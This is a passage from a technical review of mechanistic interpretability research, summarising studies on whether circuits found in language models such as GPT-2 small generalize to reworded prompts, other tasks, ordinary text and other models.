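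In a DoubleIO prompt both names occur twice, so discarding repeated names leaves no answer. In a TripleIO prompt "Mary" occurs three times and "John" twice, so a circuit that suppresses the most repeated name should answer "John". Nainani and colleagues wrote 200 prompts of each type and measured the average logit difference between "Mary" and "John":

| Prompts | Full model | Published circuit | Circuit divided by model |
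|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| DoubleIO | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| TripleIO | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

Each extra "Mary" in the prompt lowers the probability the model gives to "Mary" relative to the other name. A logit difference of 2.12 gives "Mary" about 89 per cent of the probability shared by the two names, and 1.23 gives about 77 per cent. The circuit's performance hardly drops, and its accuracy is nearly perfect. Because the circuit does not reproduce the model's decline, it describes the model poorly, even though its performance looks like impressive generalization.

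The cause was the ablation of everything outside the circuit. The IOI circuit specifies token positions as well as heads. In the original sentences, the heads that detect repetition only needed input from the second "John", so the circuit includes connections from that token and leaves out the rest. In a DoubleIO prompt, the ablation therefore cuts off the second "Mary", and the only repeated name these heads can detect is "John". The S-inhibition heads then reduce the name movers' attention to "John", and the circuit gives the right answer. Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 hacking", where S2 is their label for the second mention of the subject. In the full model, where nothing is ablated, one S-inhibition head divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary", but in the isolated circuit the same head gives "John" more than twice as much attention as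 "Mary".

They then restored the missing input. Adding 10 connections from the second "Mary" to the circuit's original 110 lowered its logit difference on DoubleIO to 1.62, about 77 per cent of the model's. For TripleIO, adding 20 connections lowered it to 0.97, or 79 per cent. Both enlarged circuits use the same 26 heads as before. Their connections largely overlap with the original's because they were built by adding to it. A fresh search with path patching gives better evidence of overlap. It again picked out the original name movers and S-inhibition heads, and found no other head with a large enough direct effect to count as a new name mover.

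GPT-2 small therefore uses the same heads on these sentences, but not the same rule. How it decides which repeated name to suppress is less clear. Some of the S-inhibition heads favour "John" even in the full model, which helps explain why the model is usually right. The model also does better when "Mary" is the first name in the sentence, and one of the previous token heads attends mostly to whichever name came first. Nainani and colleagues leave the rest of the explanation to later work.

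### Comparing prompts of different lengths

The connections DoubleIO required lead to heads already in the circuit, but from a different word. Many automatic methods for finding circuits can't represent this difference because they include a connection either at every token or not at all. Such a method would have included the second "Mary" from the start, so S2 hacking couldn't have occurred, but nobody would have learned that the position mattered.

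Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that ignoring positions can also make circuit discovery methods select the wrong connections. These methods score each connection by its effect on the output, and they usually add up the scores from all positions. A connection that scores 100 at one word and −100 at another therefore totals 0 and is left out, although it matters at both. A connection with a small effect at many words can also outrank one with a large effect at a single word. On IOI in GPT-2 small, preventing this cancellation changed 17.1 per cent of the connections ranked in the top 1 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent when one method was applied to different subsets of the prompts.

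Keeping the positions separate is easy if all prompts have the same length and each position always has the same role. It is harder if one prompt is about a "war" and the next about the "Black Plague", because the second name takes up more tokens and shifts everything after it. Haklay and colleagues solve this with a schema, a list of labelled spans that every prompt contains in the same order. "War" and "Black Plague" both fill the span labelled "Subject", whatever their length. The method works as follows:

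1. On each prompt, score every connection between components at particular tokens.
2. For each pair of components, add up the scores of all connections that run from one span to another.
3. Average these sums over the prompts and build a circuit from the strongest connections between spans.
4. To test the circuit on a prompt, translate each connection between spans back into the connections between tokens that it covers.

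The score of a connection e between spans is therefore

g(e) = (1 / |D|) Σₓ Σₑ′ gₓ(e′)

where D is the set of prompts, x is one prompt, and e′ runs over the token-level connections in x that e covers.

Across two models and three tasks, circuits found this way balanced size and faithfulness better than circuits without positions. Schemas written by a language model worked about as well as those written by people. But scores within a span are still added together, so effects of opposite sign on "Black" and "Plague" could cancel. The prompts also have to share one structure. A schema made for the original prompt doesn't fit a DoubleIO prompt, because the latter has an extra sentence.

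### 136 pairs of variants

Nainani and colleagues tested one circuit on two new kinds of prompt. Rai and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, using four tasks with GPT-2 small, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Two of the tasks were IOI and addition. In the third, sequence completion, the model continues a repeated pattern of words. In the fourth, entity binding, the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to say what one of the boxes contains.

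They wrote 32 variants of these tasks. Some made the task more complex by adding a third person to the IOI sentence or listing up to eight boxes. Others changed the sentence structure, the order of the names or the position of the box in question. A few replaced the vocabulary, for instance by calling the people "Person X" and "Person Y". For each variant, they used 600 prompts to find a circuit, keeping the highest-scoring 5 per cent of connections, and tested it on 200 others. They compared two variants only if they differed in one respect, and left out models that couldn't do a task.

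Suppose circuit Cᵢ comes from variant i, and Dⱼ is the set of test prompts for variant j. Rai and colleagues count the transfer from i to j as a failure if

f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) > noise

where f is faithfulness. The new prompts thus have their own circuit as the standard of comparison. To estimate the noise, they repeatedly resampled the test prompts and measured how much a circuit's score varied. It was typically about 0.056.

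| Task | Pairs | Transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Only about a third of the pairs transferred in both directions. But three quarters of all pairs come from entity binding, so the totals mostly reflect that task.

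Some of the losses are large. In Qwen, the circuit found on questions about the first of eight boxes had a faithfulness of only 0.27 on questions about the eighth, compared with 0.93 for the circuit found on those questions. (The paper's text gives 0.93 as the first-box circuit's score on its own prompts, but the full results give 0.80.) But the eighth-box circuit scored 1.22 on questions about the first box, outperforming both the first-box circuit and the full model.

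Rai and colleagues suggest that in such one-way transfer, one mechanism may include the other, or the two may be different and partly overlap. The detailed results suggest another possible explanation, that the search sometimes returned a poor circuit. On lists of three boxes, Qwen's three-box circuit scored only 0.41, while its two-box circuit scored 0.82. So if the three-box circuit also does badly elsewhere, that may have nothing to do with how Qwen handles longer lists.

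They regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as the strongest evidence of different mechanisms. Four of the seven come from IOI. Three of those four are the change from names to "Person X" and "Person Y", which failed in all three models. In GPT-2 small, the circuit for names scored 0.56 on the letters, against 0.83 for the letters' own circuit. The circuit for letters scored 0.60 on the names, against 0.73 for the names' own circuit. The other three pairs all involve questions about the last of eight boxes. Any loss beyond the noise counts as a failure, so some of these failures are small. For example, one circuit for the eighth box scored 0.92 on questions about the fourth, against a standard of 0.98.

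It is also hard to reword a task without changing it. The letter prompts end in "Person", a word that has already appeared several times, always followed by one of the possible answers. The model may be able to use this pattern, which the original sentences lack. Another variant was meant to be a passive version of IOI, but in "John was given a drink by" the missing name is the giver, so the answer is no longer an indirect object. In Llama, the circuit found on ordinary IOI sentences scored 0.90 on the passive ones, about the same as the 0.88 scored by the circuit found on the passive sentences themselves. The circuit seems to supply the other name whether that person is the giver or the recipient.

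### One circuit from two tasks

Researchers normally average each connection's scores over all their prompts, which produces one circuit even if the model handles some prompts differently from others. To test the effect of this averaging, Rai and colleagues mixed two tasks, addition and entity binding. In Llama, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and −0.17 on entity binding, while the entity-binding circuit scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.12 on addition. Neither explained the other task. A circuit found on an equal mix of addition and entity-binding prompts was no larger than the other two, and it scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding.

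The connections in the mixed circuit show that the search had joined two circuits together. Of these connections, 28 per cent occur in both of the separate circuits, 15 per cent only in the addition circuit, 55 per cent only in the entity-binding circuit, and 2 per cent in neither. High faithfulness alone would not have revealed this, so a faithful circuit for IOI could likewise combine several ways of doing the task.

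Two of nine task pairs failed to show the effect when connections were scored with an older, cruder method. In one of them, the mixed circuit favoured addition, reaching 0.71 on that task and 0.08 on entity binding. Rai and colleagues argue that mechanisms can be joined without anyone noticing, and their evidence supports that.

The proposed remedy is to sort the prompts before looking for circuits, by grouping those in which similar connections matter and finding one circuit for each group. This separated different tasks completely. It also mostly or completely separated the two variants in all seven pairs that had failed in both directions, but the resulting circuits clearly specialized in different variants in only four of them. For the other 129 pairs, the groups were not consistently more informative than random ones.

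### Different circuits with the same function

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* tests whether a model processes two variants of a task differently when they produce circuits with different connections. It uses a task where the words vary but the rule stays fixed. Each prompt contains five random words, a target word, ten unrelated words, and then the first five again. The model should then repeat the target. The researchers drew four sets of words from different frequency bands, based on how often the words occur in the training text of Pythia, a family of open models. A fifth set mixed the bands in their natural proportions. The researchers obtained 75 circuits from five models of 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using three independent samples of words for each set.

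In the largest model, two circuits from different bands shared 37 per cent of their combined connections, and two from the same band shared only 39 per cent. Most of the variation therefore came from repeating the search with new words of the same sort.

The researchers next tested whether the remaining differences between the five sets of connections matter. They started with the core, the connections that all five sets share, and added the connections that distinguish one band's circuit. Connections specialized for rare words should raise accuracy much more on rare words than on common ones. In the largest model, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and by 73.3 points on the others, so the gain on the other bands was 0.97 times the gain on their own. In the smallest model, this ratio was 0.81. In the four larger models, the connections found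 in at least three of the five sets recovered nearly all of the full circuit's accuracy.

They also copied the residual stream at the last token from a prompt in one band into a run on a prompt from another. In the four larger models, the output matched the copied prompt's answer at least 94 per cent of the time, and it made almost no difference whether the bands matched. But in most of the models the swap worked best near the last layer, where the answer is almost fully computed, so the result is weak evidence about the earlier steps.

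To check that the procedure could detect a real difference, they trained ten small transformers on a task in which the first token of the prompt determines whether to copy a word from the prompt or ignore the prompt and use a memorized table. Seven learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads and the table on MLP layers. Circuits for the two rules shared 21 per cent of their connections, compared with 79 per cent for repeated searches on one rule. The connections specific to one rule did not help with the other. The procedure can therefore detect separate mechanisms, at least when they are this distinct.

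A smaller replication with subject-verb agreement gave similar results. A circuit's benefit to other bands was 0.94 to 0.99 times its benefit to its own band. Only one of the five models showed a statistically reliable advantage for a circuit's own band, and that advantage was 1.9 percentage points.

### Do the two results conflict?

The two studies mostly don't conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* objects to inferring different mechanisms from different connections alone, but it explicitly doesn't claim that every structural difference is meaningless. It asks researchers to test each circuit on the other condition's prompts. Rai and colleagues did that, and they base their main claim on the cases where the circuits failed. The two studies also vary different things. Replacing common words with rare ones doesn't change the copying rule, while asking about the eighth box instead of the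 first may well require a different way of finding the answer.

The two studies agree where their tasks are nearly the same. The sequence completion task used by Rai and colleagues also involves continuing a repeated pattern, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions, although the circuits shared on average only 50 to 61 per cent of their connections, depending on the model. More generally, overlap was a poor guide to transfer in their results. The median overlap was 54 per cent for pairs that transferred both ways and 55 per cent for pairs that transferred one way. It was noticeably lower, at 45 per cent, only for the seven pairs that failed both ways.

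Some of the 86 one-way failures may come from noise in the circuit search, which Rai and colleagues ran only once for each variant. Their noise estimate covers only the choice of test prompts. In the largest Pythia model, only 21 to 27 per cent of connections recurred in all three searches on the same band. Those circuits did work about equally well on one another's prompts, so an unstable search need not cause failed transfers, but that result came from another search method and other models. Repeating the search several times for each variant would show how many of the one-way failures are real. Until then, the failures in both directions between names and letters, which occurred in three different models, are much better evidence of separate mechanisms than the total of 93 pairs with some failure.

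### A separate circuit for each prompt

Finding a separate circuit for each prompt would avoid averaging. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) do this in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*. Their method needs only one run of the model and no second prompt. It starts from the components that directly affect the answer and identifies, for each attention head, which earlier components made it attend where it did. It then repeats this step for those components. Each link in the resulting circuit also records the signal that passes along it, as a direction in the residual stream.

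They applied this to IOI prompts with 15 different wordings and both orders of the names, and grouped the prompts by how similar their circuits were. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clean groups, one for sentences that mention the recipient first ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave") and one for sentences that mention the giver first. The rest of the wording made no clear difference. In Pythia-160M, a model of about the same size, the circuits instead formed many small groups that corresponded to the wording.

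The two groups in GPT-2 small still share most of their components. Both use the same name mover head, but it receives different signals. If the recipient comes second, four earlier heads mark that name with a signal labelled "second item in a parallel pair" in Franco and colleagues' study, and the name mover responds to it. That signal can't pick out a recipient who comes first, so the name mover then relies on more general cues about parallel and repeated structure. A language model wrote these labels, and only 63 per cent of the signals in GPT-2 small had an interpretable description by the study's statistical test, so the exact wording shouldn't carry much weight.

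These groups rest on similarities between circuits, the kind of evidence that *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns about, and Franco and colleagues didn't test one group's circuit on the other's prompts. Rai and colleagues ran a similar test on GPT-2 small. The circuit they found on recipient-first sentences scored 0.52 on giver-first sentences, compared with 0.85 for the giver-first circuit. On recipient-first sentences, the giver-first circuit scored 0.55 and the recipient-first circuit scored 0.59. So the order of the names affects how well a circuit works, mainly when a recipient-first circuit is used on giver-first sentences. This fits the earlier finding by Wang and colleagues that the S-inhibition heads rely more on a name's place in the sentence than on the name itself.

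Translation changes the wording more drastically. Franco and colleagues wrote IOI prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese for mGPT, a multilingual model. The circuits grouped first by the order of the names and then by language, though Spanish and Portuguese prompts mixed more than the others. Circuits differed more when the languages were less closely related, with a correlation of 0.88. That correlation rests on only six pairs of languages, and Franco and colleagues call it suggestive.

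### Choices that create or remove overlap

Much of this evidence depends on a measure of how much two circuits overlap, and that measure can be fragile. Sheng and Fu (2026) show this in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, by comparing two versions of one transformer rather than two wordings. One version was ordinary, and the other had 75 per cent of its weights fixed at zero. They trained both to choose the next step in short logical proofs written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. Because these proofs have known rules and an exact right answer, Sheng and Fu could change the names and the distracting premises without changing the logic.

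Sheng and Fu selected the ten most heavily used attention heads in each circuit and measured the overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. Many heads had equal scores, so the result depended on how the program broke ties. The overlap was 0.666 when it went through the heads in a fixed order, which tended to select the same ones both times, and 0.028 when it broke ties at random. The models, circuits and scores were the same in both cases, so the higher figure is weak evidence that the two versions rely on much the same heads.

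High overlap can also come from the size of the groups being compared. Repeated searches on one version of the model found groups of connections that overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80, but random groups of the same size overlapped by 0.75 to 0.77. Sheng and Fu therefore recommend that researchers report how they found each circuit, how they broke ties, at what level they compared the circuits, and how much overlap to expect by chance.

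Rai and colleagues do give such reference points. Two random circuits would have an overlap of 0.026, and circuits from two halves of the same variant's prompts had an overlap of 0.58. The seven pairs that failed in both directions had overlaps of 0.30 to 0.48, far above chance.

Measured faithfulness also depends on which connections a test keeps. Some studies choose a set of heads and keep all of their outgoing connections, while others keep only the connections that the search selected. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, keeping all outgoing connections instead of only the selected ones raised the measured accuracy of the shared core by 22 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model and by 85 points in the largest. An incomplete circuit could then look almost perfect because it could still use many paths that the search had rejected.

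### From one model to another

Researchers can't look for a circuit in another model just by checking the heads in the same positions. One of the name mover heads in GPT-2 small is in the tenth layer, but the head in the same position in Pythia-160M has different weights and may do something unrelated. Researchers therefore have to decide what would count as the same mechanism.

One option is to check whether the same pattern of successes and failures recurs across models. Some of the results from Rai and colleagues do recur. Sequence completion transferred both ways in all three models, and transfer between names and letters failed both ways in all three. Other results varied, such as entity binding, where 19 of 51 pairs transferred both ways in Llama but only 9 of 50 did in Qwen. Franco and colleagues also found a contrast between GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, and someone who had studied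 only GPT-2 small would have concluded that wording hardly matters to the IOI circuit.

Researchers can also compare the algorithm regardless of which heads carry it out, as Tigges and colleagues (2024) did in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*. They followed circuits for IOI and other simple tasks in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, over 300 billion tokens of training. Individual heads gained and lost their roles during training, but the overall algorithm stayed the same, and similar kinds of heads appeared in models of different sizes. This is encouraging for learning about larger models from GPT-2 small. However, *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* notes that the study compared circuits at the level of whole heads and didn't test whether the changes in structure affected what the circuits do.

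Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, argues that "the same mechanism" can mean at least five things. Components in two models may do the same job, develop at a similar point in training, be in similar layers, interact with other components in similar ways, or correspond to similar structures in the weights. A claim can hold in one sense and fail in another, so researchers who generalize from one model should specify which sense they mean.

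Trott tested this on heads that attend to the previous token, as the previous token heads in the IOI circuit do. The models were versions of Pythia with 14 to 410 million parameters, trained several times from different random seeds. The heads developed along very similar curves from seed to seed, and in larger models they appeared earlier, developed faster and reached higher peaks. Their location was less consistent. Models of the same size that differ only in their seed are about as similar as separately trained models can be, yet even between them it is safer to predict that such a head will form, and roughly when, than to predict its layer.

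## Do the same components do the same work in ordinary text?

Most of the text a language model processes looks nothing like a template, even a reworded one. To find out what a component does in such text, researchers first find the component on a minimal task and guess what its job is. They then run the model on a large sample of ordinary text, look for places where ablating the component makes the predictions worse, and measure how much of this damage the guess explains. This shows how much of the component's work in ordinary text is the job it did on the minimal task.

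Researchers usually measure the damage by the loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A lower loss is better.

The results vary widely. One attention head in GPT-2 small does mostly the same job throughout ordinary text. Researchers found a head in Pythia-1.4B through one job it does, but that job accounts for well under half of the head's usefulness.

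### Induction heads and repeated text

Induction heads, four of which belong to the circuit for indirect object identification (IOI), continue repeated text. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined them using a sequence of random tokens that occurs twice. When a token appears again, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time and raises that token's logit. Because the tokens are random, knowledge of language doesn't help the model predict them, and it can succeed only by using the first occurrence of the sequence.

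In ordinary text, models predict later tokens better than earlier ones because they have more preceding text to use. Olsson and colleagues measured this improvement by comparing the loss at the 500th token with the loss at the 50th. When they ablated the induction heads in small attention-only models, almost all of the improvement disappeared. In these models, heads defined by their behavior on random tokens evidently account for most of this improvement on real text.

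The case is weaker for larger models. In small models with MLP layers, the ablations showed that induction heads help the model use earlier text, but couldn't establish that they account for most of that ability. Olsson and colleagues did no ablations on their largest models and relied on correlations instead. For example, induction heads form at the same early point in training when models suddenly get better at using earlier text.

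They also found heads in a model with 13 billion parameters that do more than copy. When the model read the same sentence in English, French and German, one head attended to the earlier translation of the word that came next. Another head was tested on lines such as "June grape: 1" and "purple frog: 2", where the number stands for a combination of categories. It placed about 65 per cent of its attention on earlier lines with the same combination. Both heads also copy random sequences, so both fit the definition of an induction head. The examples don't show how often induction heads behave in these ways.

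*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds ablations in models with up to 3 billion parameters. Without their induction heads, the two smaller models predicted synthetic sequences no better than chance, and the largest did much worse than before. Ablating the same number of other heads had little effect. This is good causal evidence, but again most of it comes from artificial sequences.

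### A head that seemed to work against the answer

The negative name movers in the IOI circuit lower the score of the right name, and Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) studied one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, on OpenWebText and found that it corrects a common mistake. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" because the word has just occurred. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which makes "war" more likely.

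To see how typical this is, they looked at the 5 per cent of predictions where the head mattered most, which account for half of its total benefit. In 80 per cent of a sample of these, the head attended strongly to an earlier word that was among the model's top ten predictions when the head received its input, and that word was among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowered most.

They then measured how much of the head's behaviour this explains across all the text. They replaced the head with a restricted version that could do nothing except lower the logit of a word it attended to, and only if that word was among the 5 per cent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly. The share explained is

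1 − D(restricted) / D(ablated)

where D is the average KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities move from the original ones. A restricted head that left every prediction unchanged would score 1, and one that did no better than ablation would score 0. The result was 76.9 per cent overall, and 88.1 per cent in the hundredth of cases where the head matters most. McDougall and colleagues don't explain exactly when the head suppresses a word or how strongly.

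On this account, the head suppresses "Mary" in the IOI circuit because the name movers predict it and it already appears in the sentence. The head would do the same to any other repeated word that was predicted, and has no special connection to names or indirect objects. This also explains part of the compensation that Wang and colleagues observed when they ablated the name movers. Ablation weakens the prediction of "Mary", which leaves less to suppress, and the two negative heads account for 39 per cent of the recovery.

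IOI drew attention to the head, but the description based on IOI made a generally useful head look like a strange part of one task. Researchers had to study the head on ordinary text to correct this mistake. Olah warned about this kind of mistake after studying arithmetic.

### Heads that count up

In *Successor Heads*, Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023) looked for attention heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "2" into "3". They used eight series, including numbers, months and letters. A head qualified if, for more than half of the items, it raised the logit of the next item above those of all others in the series. They found such heads in models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters.

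They then took the best such head in Pythia-1.4B and ran the model on 128 random passages from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Wherever ablating the head increased the loss, they recorded what the head seemed to be doing. Counting up accounted for 38.2 per cent of the head's total reduction in loss, and another 28.7 per cent fitted none of their categories.

The remaining third came from copying, predicting a later item that wasn't the next one, and acronyms. For example, the head helped the model begin the abbreviation that follows "Medical Research Council Technology". Testing the head only on days and months would not have revealed this. These findings don't contradict the claim that the head can count up, but the name "successor head" describes only the largest of its known functions.

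The two percentages measure different things, so they don't show that the head in GPT-2 small is twice as well understood. McDougall and colleagues tested how well a proposed mechanism reproduces the head's effects. Gould and colleagues sorted cases into categories, and they classified a case as counting up if the correct token came next in its series after any of the five tokens the head attended to most. Some of these matches could be coincidences.

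Both percentages also measure only a head's direct effect on the output. The copy-suppressing head's effect is mostly direct, but the same measure would miss most of what the S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit do, because they work by changing where the name mover heads attend.

### Heads that count down

Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (July 2026) applied the two-step method to a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, in *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*. They asked it for sentences of a given length that ended in a given word, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model nearly always got the length right for targets below 11 words.

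The model writes a whole sentence here, but the researchers reduced the measurement to one token. They paired prompts that asked for sentences of different lengths ending in the same word, and kept the pairs where both replies began with the same words. They cut off the longer reply where the shorter one would end, patched in activations from the prompt that asked for the shorter sentence, and measured the logit of the requested last word, "telescope". If the logit rose, the patch had transferred the shorter length.

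The patch worked at the token "-word", which follows the number in the prompt, from about layer 4 to layer 18. The length information therefore apparently moves from "-word" to later tokens in layer 18. Three attention heads in that layer drew noticeably on "-word", and their combined output grew steadily towards the end of the sentence.

To search for other uses, Dunefsky and colleagues built probes, which are directions in the model's activations. One probe was the average attention output of layer 18 two words before the end of a sentence, minus the average at all other positions. They ran the probes on 10,000 samples from the Pile and 5,000 chat conversations. A language model summarized the high-scoring passages, and the researchers selected the ones they found interesting.

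The probes responded near the ends of tweets quoted in news articles, DNA sequences that followed others of equal length, and SHA-256 hashes, which are codes with a fixed number of characters. They also responded in haikus, lists of coin tosses, numbers rounded to a set number of digits, and text tables with cells of equal width. In many of these cases, the model has to infer the length from the type of text or from earlier examples.

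The search shows a wide range of uses, but it gives no share comparable to those for the two earlier heads. The examples are hand-picked, and a high score shows only that the activations resemble those in the sentence task, not that they affect the model's output. The probes also appear to use the output of the whole attention layer, so other heads in that layer could activate them.

The DNA example did lead to a causal test. Dunefsky and colleagues wrote prompts with two random strings of equal length, followed by a third. They replaced the activations at the closing marks of the first two strings with activations from a prompt with shorter strings, and the model then usually predicted that the third string would end at about the shorter length. Llama therefore stores the length at these marks. Because the patch replaced all the activations there, it doesn't prove that the three heads use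 this information. The evidence that they do is that the vectors they use to find a length are similar in both settings.

### Twenty tasks in Python

A component of an ordinary model is connected to so many others that its connections reveal little about its other jobs. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a study from OpenAI, trained models in which most of the weights are zero. In the sparsest, only about one weight in a thousand is not. They trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 tasks, each with two possible completions. These are five of them:

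| What varies | Possible completions |
|---|---|
| A string opens with a single or a double quotation mark | The matching closing mark |
| A variable starts as a set or as a string | `.add` or `+=` |
| A list is flat or nested | `]` or `]]` |
| A loop begins with "for" or "while" | `in` or `:` |
| A loop has one variable or two | `range` or `enumerate` |

For each task, they removed as much of the model as they could while keeping the loss on the task at a fixed level, and what remained was the circuit. Its units were much smaller than attention heads, such as single neurons and single channels within a head. On average, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in an ordinary, dense model with a similar loss on its training text. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

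Gao and colleagues replaced each removed unit's activation with its average over the whole training distribution. This avoids the problem with Wang and colleagues' method, which averaged over IOI prompts. It also finds parts that do the same thing in both prompts of a pair, which patching would miss, such as the part that carries the variable's name in the set-or-string task.

The circuit for closing strings consists of two neurons in an early MLP layer and a later attention head. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and the other responds positively to double marks and negatively to single ones. The attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal from there to the end of the string, where the model uses it to choose the closing mark.

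The circuit uses only 9 of the 41 connections that its two neurons and two attention channels have to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues hope that 41 is few enough for someone to work out the circuit without prompts designed for it. They are less hopeful about the other two circuits they studied closely. The main components of the circuit that tracks variable types have 100 connections. Those of the circuit that counts brackets have 283, and the parts left out of its description have another 1,217.

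Gao and colleagues also checked whether the units mean the same thing across all the training text, and found that only some do. One channel was positive inside strings with double quotation marks, negative inside strings with single ones, and near zero elsewhere, but they say they picked this example because it was unusually clean.

In the string task, one input to the attention head seemed to be constant. Fixing this input at a constant value across all the training text raised the loss by 0.000026 per token, while setting it to zero raised the loss by 0.000147. Treating the input as constant therefore preserved about 82 per cent of its usefulness on text well beyond the task.

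The training text was Python code that other language models had generated, so even the whole training distribution is narrower than what most language models are trained on. The method is also unlikely to be practical for leading models, because sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense ones of similar ability.

### A prediction about longer lists

The circuit that counts brackets led to a more demanding test. The model has to close a flat list with one bracket and a nested list with two, which it does in three steps:

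1. A detector becomes active at every opening bracket.
2. An attention head spreads its attention evenly over the text, and so computes the average of the detector's activity.
3. A second head compares this average with a threshold. If the average is higher, the model writes two closing brackets.

The signal is therefore roughly

signal = number of opening brackets / number of tokens

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the threshold is 0.06 and the text has 25 tokens. A flat list with one opening bracket gives a signal of 1/25 = 0.04, and a nested list with two gives 2/25 = 0.08, so the model gets both right. But if the nested list grows to 50 tokens with the same two brackets, its signal drops to 2/50 = 0.04, and the model should mistake it for a flat one.

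Gao and colleagues found this failure. On long nested lists, the complete model wrote one closing bracket where it needed two, and its errors tracked the strength of the signal. The circuit also implies that unmatched opening brackets earlier in the text should make the model treat a flat list as nested. When they put such brackets in a comment before a flat list, the model wrote two closing brackets.

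Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This result is a strong defence of minimal tasks. The researchers found a mechanism by studying a choice between two completions, then used it to predict a mistake on inputs unlike those they had started from. The prediction also held in models they hadn't analysed. Few people would have guessed that the model takes an average, rather than simply that it counts brackets, and only the average explains why length matters.

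However, the result for dense models is only evidence about their behaviour. Long lists might cause the error for some other reason, such as difficulty finding the first bracket. To show that these models also take an average, researchers would have to find the signal inside them and change it. The test lists were also written to cause the error, so they don't show how often it occurs in real code.

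### What single weights do

In the more recent *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) started with individual weights instead of a task and tried to describe where in a model's training text a given weight matters. They set the weight to zero, collected the places where predictions changed most, and had a language model write short rules for recognizing such places. In a model trained on children's stories, for example, one weight mattered mostly near words such as "called" and "shouted".

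To test a rule, they kept the weight only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance came back, which they call recovery. They then kept it only where the rule did not apply, and call the result the inverse. The score is

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

A rule that is too narrow has low recovery, and one that misses important cases has a high inverse. A weight passed if its best rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of all positions. These are the percentages of nonzero weights that passed:

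| Model | On the text used to write the rule | On new text | Reliably, over ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse code model from Gao and colleagues | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse story model | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense story model | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

In Pythia-70M, about one weight in eight seems to have a simple role when judged on a single body of text, but hardly any pass the strictest test. Even in the sparse code model, most weights fail. Some may fail because their effect is too small to measure reliably. Among the weights with large effects in the two sparse models, roughly a quarter pass. The rules also cover only when a weight matters, not what it does.

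### Interpretations that change with the data

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues had met the same problem years earlier, in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They studied single neurons in BERT, an older language model, by collecting the ten sentences that activated each neuron most. For neuron 221, the top sentences from the question website Quora were questions about the meaning of songs, those from Wikipedia described events and began with a date, and those from a collection of novels were about someone taking an object out of a bag or pocket.

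Other neurons behaved like neuron 221. The researchers found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets of sentences that most activated a neuron, compared with 14 per cent of randomly chosen sets. But neurons had, on average, 2.5 different patterns each across four collections of text. Random directions in the model's activations produced patterns about as often as neurons did.

Bolukbasi and colleagues suggest an explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the top ten sentences for any direction will often resemble one another, whatever the direction represents. Each collection also occupies its own region of activation space, so the top ten differ from one collection to the next. Still, for 1.9 per cent of neuron-word pairs, far more than chance would predict, the word became steadily more or less common in all four collections as the neuron's activation rose.

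All four collections consisted of sentences that people had written for other purposes, not minimal tasks, and each led to a convincing but incomplete answer. Using ordinary text is therefore not enough if it all comes from one source. Looking only at the strongest activations is also risky. The survey of uses for the countdown heads has this weakness, although the researchers had already fixed the direction using a task with a causal test.

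Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, found that an explanation can also fail after passing a quantitative test. They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and up to 10 levels of nesting, and simplified the vectors that determine where the second attention layer attends. With these vectors reduced to four dimensions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training. On new patterns, the original remained almost perfect, but the simplified model often disagreed with it.

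Another simplification forced each position to put all its attention on one token. This worked well for new patterns, but on sequences nested more deeply than any in training, the simplified model did slightly better than the original. Relying on it would therefore have led someone to overestimate the original model, rather than underestimate it as they would have with the four-dimensional version.

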